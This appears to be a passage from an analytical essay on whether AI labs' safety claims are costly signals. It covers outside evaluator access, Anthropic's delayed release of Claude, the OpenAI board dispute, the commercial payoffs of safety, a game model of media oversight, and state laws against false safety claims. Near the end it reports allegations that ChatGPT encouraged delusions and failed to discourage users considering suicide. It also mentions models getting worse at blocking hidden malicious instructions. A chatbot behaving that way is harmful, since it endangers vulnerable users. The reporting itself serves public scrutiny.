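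The objection about authority is hard to answer. METR can criticise Anthropic but can't fine it or stop a release, whereas the nuclear industry's safety institute could take its findings to a regulator that could shut a plant. The social ties matter too, though METR's November reports are some evidence that those ties have not silenced METR. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had withheld.

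OpenAI's assessors depend on the lab in similar ways. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company the lab might want to buy is an awkward choice of outside assessor.

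Irene Solaiman, now policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face has a stake in the subject because it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. But her point about repeatable tests applies to METR's November assessment, which nobody else can repeat without the redacted evidence.

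### The five checks

Altman copied Amodei's promise, so Anthropic was first to commit publicly. Neither lab clearly led in practice, because the arrangements that followed drew on work both had already begun.

In September, Altman adopted Anthropic's phrase "employee-like access" within hours. In November, OpenAI offered access based on "what each evaluation needs". Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Two months after Altman adopted the phrase, OpenAI had delivered only part of that access.

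Each lab gave up some control over what outsiders may publish, and a careless lab would want to keep that control. Anthropic gave up more by renouncing its veto and limiting in advance what it could redact. Its assessment by METR also had a visible downside for the company, because METR questioned Anthropic's public account of its own progress. OpenAI has taken a similar risk by letting assessors examine unreleased models, but it kept more ways to limit what the public learns.

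Outsiders can check these arrangements better than most of the labs' earlier promises, because the evaluators can describe the restrictions placed on them. METR may say whether it considers Anthropic's redactions justified. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know about some of the gaps even when they can't see the missing information.

Neither arrangement has lasted long enough to judge. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. By then both labs will need an outside auditor to keep their commitments under the accord, and OpenAI could meet that requirement without giving evaluators the access Altman promised.

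## What a safety claim earns a lab, and what a false one costs

Critics who accuse AI labs of safety-washing assume that looking careful is good for business. Anthropic's hope for a race to the top depends on the same assumption, since rivals will copy a safety measure for commercial reasons only if it pays. There is some evidence that a reputation for safety attracts press coverage and staff, but very little that it increases sales.

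### Anthropic's first delay went unnoticed

Anthropic got almost no attention when it held back the first version of Claude, whereas GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview both made headlines when their developers held them back. Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It explained the decision in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023, the month it put Claude on the market. Until then few outsiders knew much about the model, although Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says that selected researchers had access from 2022.

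*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from CSET, the Georgetown research group that applied costly signals to AI labs, compared this delay with the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-4. CSET counts any statement or action as a costly signal if the sender will pay a price for backing down, so a public promise can qualify. It describes four kinds of cost:

- A company *ties its hands* by making a public commitment, for instance to test its models.
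- It *sinks costs* by paying at the outset, for instance for testing facilities.
- It pays *instalment costs* later, for instance by submitting to continuing verification.
- It pays *reducible costs* up front but can recover some of them, for instance by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

CSET put the Claude delay among the instalment costs, because Anthropic risked losing future revenue by waiting.

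Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks liked its system card, but CSET thought it had done less to convince people that OpenAI cared about safety. ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had overshadowed it. ChatGPT's launch alarmed competitors, even though OpenAI had meant it to be a low-key research preview and customers were already using the model behind it. Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. By contrast, CSET wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

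CSET advised companies to consider how and through which channels they disclose information, as well as whether to disclose it. For example, Anthropic may have given up a large head start by delaying Claude, but rivals couldn't imitate restraint they hadn't heard about, and customers couldn't reward it. The silence counts in Anthropic's favour, since a lab that wanted publicity would have announced the delay. But Anthropic explained its motive only when it had a product to launch, and outsiders can't tell whether Claude was ready to sell in 2022.

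### The dispute on OpenAI's board

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that Sam Altman reprimanded her in an email, saying the report had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach.

In The New Yorker's account, relayed in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman then spoke to directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, they found that he had wrongly presented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative, and considered the argument a normal boardroom debate.

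The board fired Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. She later accused him of lying to the other directors (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). But she also said they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him, after he had withheld information from them for years. The report therefore aggravated an existing conflict. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on her account.

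Altman's email suggests he thought an unfavourable safety comparison could hurt OpenAI with regulators, even if it appeared in a policy report with few readers. The email is less useful as evidence about customers.

### Customers, recruits and investors

OpenAI began talking about safety much more once it had a mass-market product. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analysed 424 articles on its website and found 64 uses of "safe" and related words in 2022, 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. Part of the increase may be because OpenAI published more, and its models also posed more risks to discuss. But "ethics" and related words never appeared more than seven times in a year. Wilfley and colleagues think companies prefer words such as "safety" and "trust" because talk of justice is more disruptive. Their counts don't show whether any of this language won customers.

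Claude's rise up the download charts during the Pentagon dispute is the clearest sign that some consumers reward a safety stance. Anthropic's revenue is much harder to interpret. It grew to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. But businesses may have bought Claude because it is good at programming, and overall spending on AI was also growing quickly.

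The timing of Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't show whether safety sells either. In an article on the AI Now Institute's website, Heidy Khlaaf said that by loosening its policy in February 2026, Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, which suggests that customers hadn't been paying for that policy. But Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week that it loosened the policy, and it announced Mythos Preview in April, so someone who believes that safety sells can credit the growth to either event. Many customers may also not have heard about the policy change.

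There is better evidence that safety claims help a lab recruit. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks job moves, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Pay, potentially valuable shares and Anthropic's rapid growth could all have contributed, but safety was clearly a reason for some senior researchers to move. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly intelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Hetzner reports that he joined Anthropic the same month. People who join a lab for its safety record may also hold the lab to it, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in 2026.

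Investors rewarded the empty pay plans that Westphal and Zajac studied, but nobody can repeat that study for the main AI announcements. Marcus points out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after it restricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly then, so there was no daily price to use in measuring the announcement's effect. Mythos Preview was also a major technical advance, and investors might have valued Anthropic as highly if it had released the model to everyone.

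### Influence over regulation

A reputation for care could protect a lab from strict rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a representative 2023 survey that Americans who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing AI development or banning advanced systems. This is only a correlation, and people who dislike regulation may already be more likely to trust companies. The survey also measured trust in AI companies in general, so even if trust weakens support for regulation, a careful lab would share the benefit with careless rivals.

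Bullock and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support restrictions. A lab that says its own model is dangerous may therefore gain trust while also convincing people that the industry needs strict rules.

Some critics think the leading labs want strict rules because small competitors could not afford to follow them. Mises Wire's *Cronyism and Regulatory Capture*, an opinion article, describes the politics of AI as part of a long-running marketing effort. The laws passed so far don't fit the critics' theory well, because the main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

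Anthropic's safety reputation also hasn't given it much influence over the Trump administration, which called it a supply-chain risk. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as isolated by its policy stances but arguably in the strongest position of any AI lab. Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* argues that Anthropic may have to give up some of its political positioning to remain trusted on the effects of AI.

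### Choosing who gets the best model

Restricting a model can be profitable in itself. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies compete on how well they find flaws and study malware. A company that gets a much better model than its rivals may win their customers, so an AI lab can affect the whole security market by choosing whom to approve.

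Axios called this the best of both worlds for Anthropic and OpenAI, because they can earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals. The labs also benefit less visibly, since approved companies have a reason to stay on good terms with them, and Anthropic's partners had to share what they learned.

Any supplier of a scarce and powerful tool would have some of this influence, whatever its reason for restricting sales. But a safety reason makes the restriction easier to defend. People would normally accuse a software company of favouritism if it refused to sell its best product to half of an industry.

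This makes restricted access less useful as a costly signal. Suppose a lab gives up $100 million in public sales but earns $70 million more from the approved customers. The restriction costs it only $30 million, which a careless lab might pay for a reputation for safety. No such figures are public for Anthropic or OpenAI. Both have since widened access, which suggests that neither was trying to keep the tools as scarce as possible.

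### Gains from refusing to hold back

Some companies have done well by releasing what others withheld. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion in August 2022, while Google was withholding Imagen on safety grounds. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued for trusting the public with such tools. Two months after the release, the company announced that it had raised $101 million.

The US military also rewarded labs that accepted fewer limits. It signed agreements for use on classified networks with Google and with SpaceX, which owns xAI, but not with Anthropic. However, the Pentagon is an unusual customer, and its quarrel with Anthropic was partly political. A bank worried about stolen data might prefer the stricter supplier.

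Few labs have rejected safety language altogether. OpenAI also accepted "all lawful purposes", but it advertised red lines at the same time. Similarly, OpenAI was selling its own safeguards and vetting when Altman attacked fear-based marketing. A lab can apparently compete by calling a rival's caution excessive without describing itself as careless.

### When news coverage makes safety pay

Customers can reward careful labs only if they can recognise them. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to test whether journalists could make this possible without help from government.

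Each developer in the model makes either a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one. Users benefit from a safe product and lose from an unsafe one. They can adopt everything, refuse everything, or follow one of two news sources. The good source investigates and is usually right, but using it costs something, such as a subscription fee. The bad source is free and no more accurate than a coin toss. Over time, developers and users switch to the strategies that have worked best.

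The table uses one of the settings from the paper, with all values multiplied by 100. The user gains 40 from adopting a safe product and loses 80 from adopting an unsafe one. A developer earns 40 for each adoption and spends 10 to make its product safe. The good source costs 5 and is right 90% of the time.

| What the user does | User's gain, safe product | User's gain, unsafe product | Developer's gain, safe product | Developer's gain, unsafe product |
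|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Adopts everything | 40 | −80 | 30 | 40 |
| Follows the bad source | 20 | −40 | 10 | 20 |
| Follows the good source | 31 | −13 | 26 | 4 |

A safe product earns the developer more only from users who follow the good source. They adopt 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, so safety brings in an extra 0.8 × 40 = 32 from each of them. With all other users, the developer loses the 10 it spent on safety. Safe development is therefore the better choice when the share of users following the good source exceeds 10/32, or about 31%. If the good source were right only 60% of the time, the extra income would be at most 8, which would not cover the cost of safety even if every user followed that source.

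Users also need a reason to pay for good reporting. With these numbers, they have one only when between about 30% and 88% of products are safe. Below that range they do better by refusing every product, and above it by trusting every developer. The model therefore tends to cycle. Good reporting makes developers careful, users stop paying for it because most products are safe, and careless developers return to exploit them.

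The cycles don't always start. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried nearly 1.2 million starting mixes of users and developers, and 38.6% of them ended with every product unsafe and nobody adopting any. The population could escape that state in a version where people occasionally changed strategy at random.

Reporting has changed companies' conduct before. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention that after Vox exposed contract clauses preventing departing OpenAI staff from criticising the company, OpenAI removed them. But Vox had obtained leaked documents, which made the claim easy to establish. Journalists who want to know whether a lab's biology filters work usually depend on what the lab discloses, so 90% accuracy may be optimistic.

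Correia da Fonseca and colleagues assume that unsafe products hurt the people who use them. Of all their assumptions, this one fits frontier labs least. If an AI model helps a stranger make a weapon, a customer who uses it to write code loses nothing by choosing it and has no selfish reason to pay for reporting on its safeguards. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out harm to society. They also assume that each user follows one source and that no source is biased. Their simulations had 50 developers, while a customer who wants a frontier model has only a few to choose from and may not be able to refuse them all.

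### What the law punishes

Toner and another former OpenAI director, Tasha McCauley, argued in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", as Hetzner reported. California and New York have since made some false safety claims illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its framework, but only the state's attorney general can sue.

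New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can have brought a case under it yet. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office said the attorney general could sue large developers for false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

In February 2026, Fortune reported an early complaint under California's SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for hacking, and the group said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied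 with the law.

Laws that penalize false safety claims could make safety claims more informative. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that a signal must not be too burdensome for honest senders, and honest labs would not incur this penalty.

But the fines are small. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. If a false claim wins $10 million in contracts and the only penalty is a single $1 million fine, a lab profits from lying even if it is certain to be caught. Losing customers or being fined for several violations would cost it more. The laws may also encourage labs to promise less, since a company that writes "may" instead of "will" is harder to catch breaking its word.

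Accurate statements can mislead too. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking hidden malicious instructions and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic disclosed these declines, but the analysts thought it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. A regulator would probably struggle to punish either company for what it chose to emphasize, since both disclosed the facts.

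OpenAI faces a larger legal threat over ordinary harm to its users. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harm.

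OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The courts have not yet decided whether its claims about ChatGPT were misleading. The states can point to specific people they say the product harmed. That would be much harder in a case about a lab's claim to have reduced the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened.
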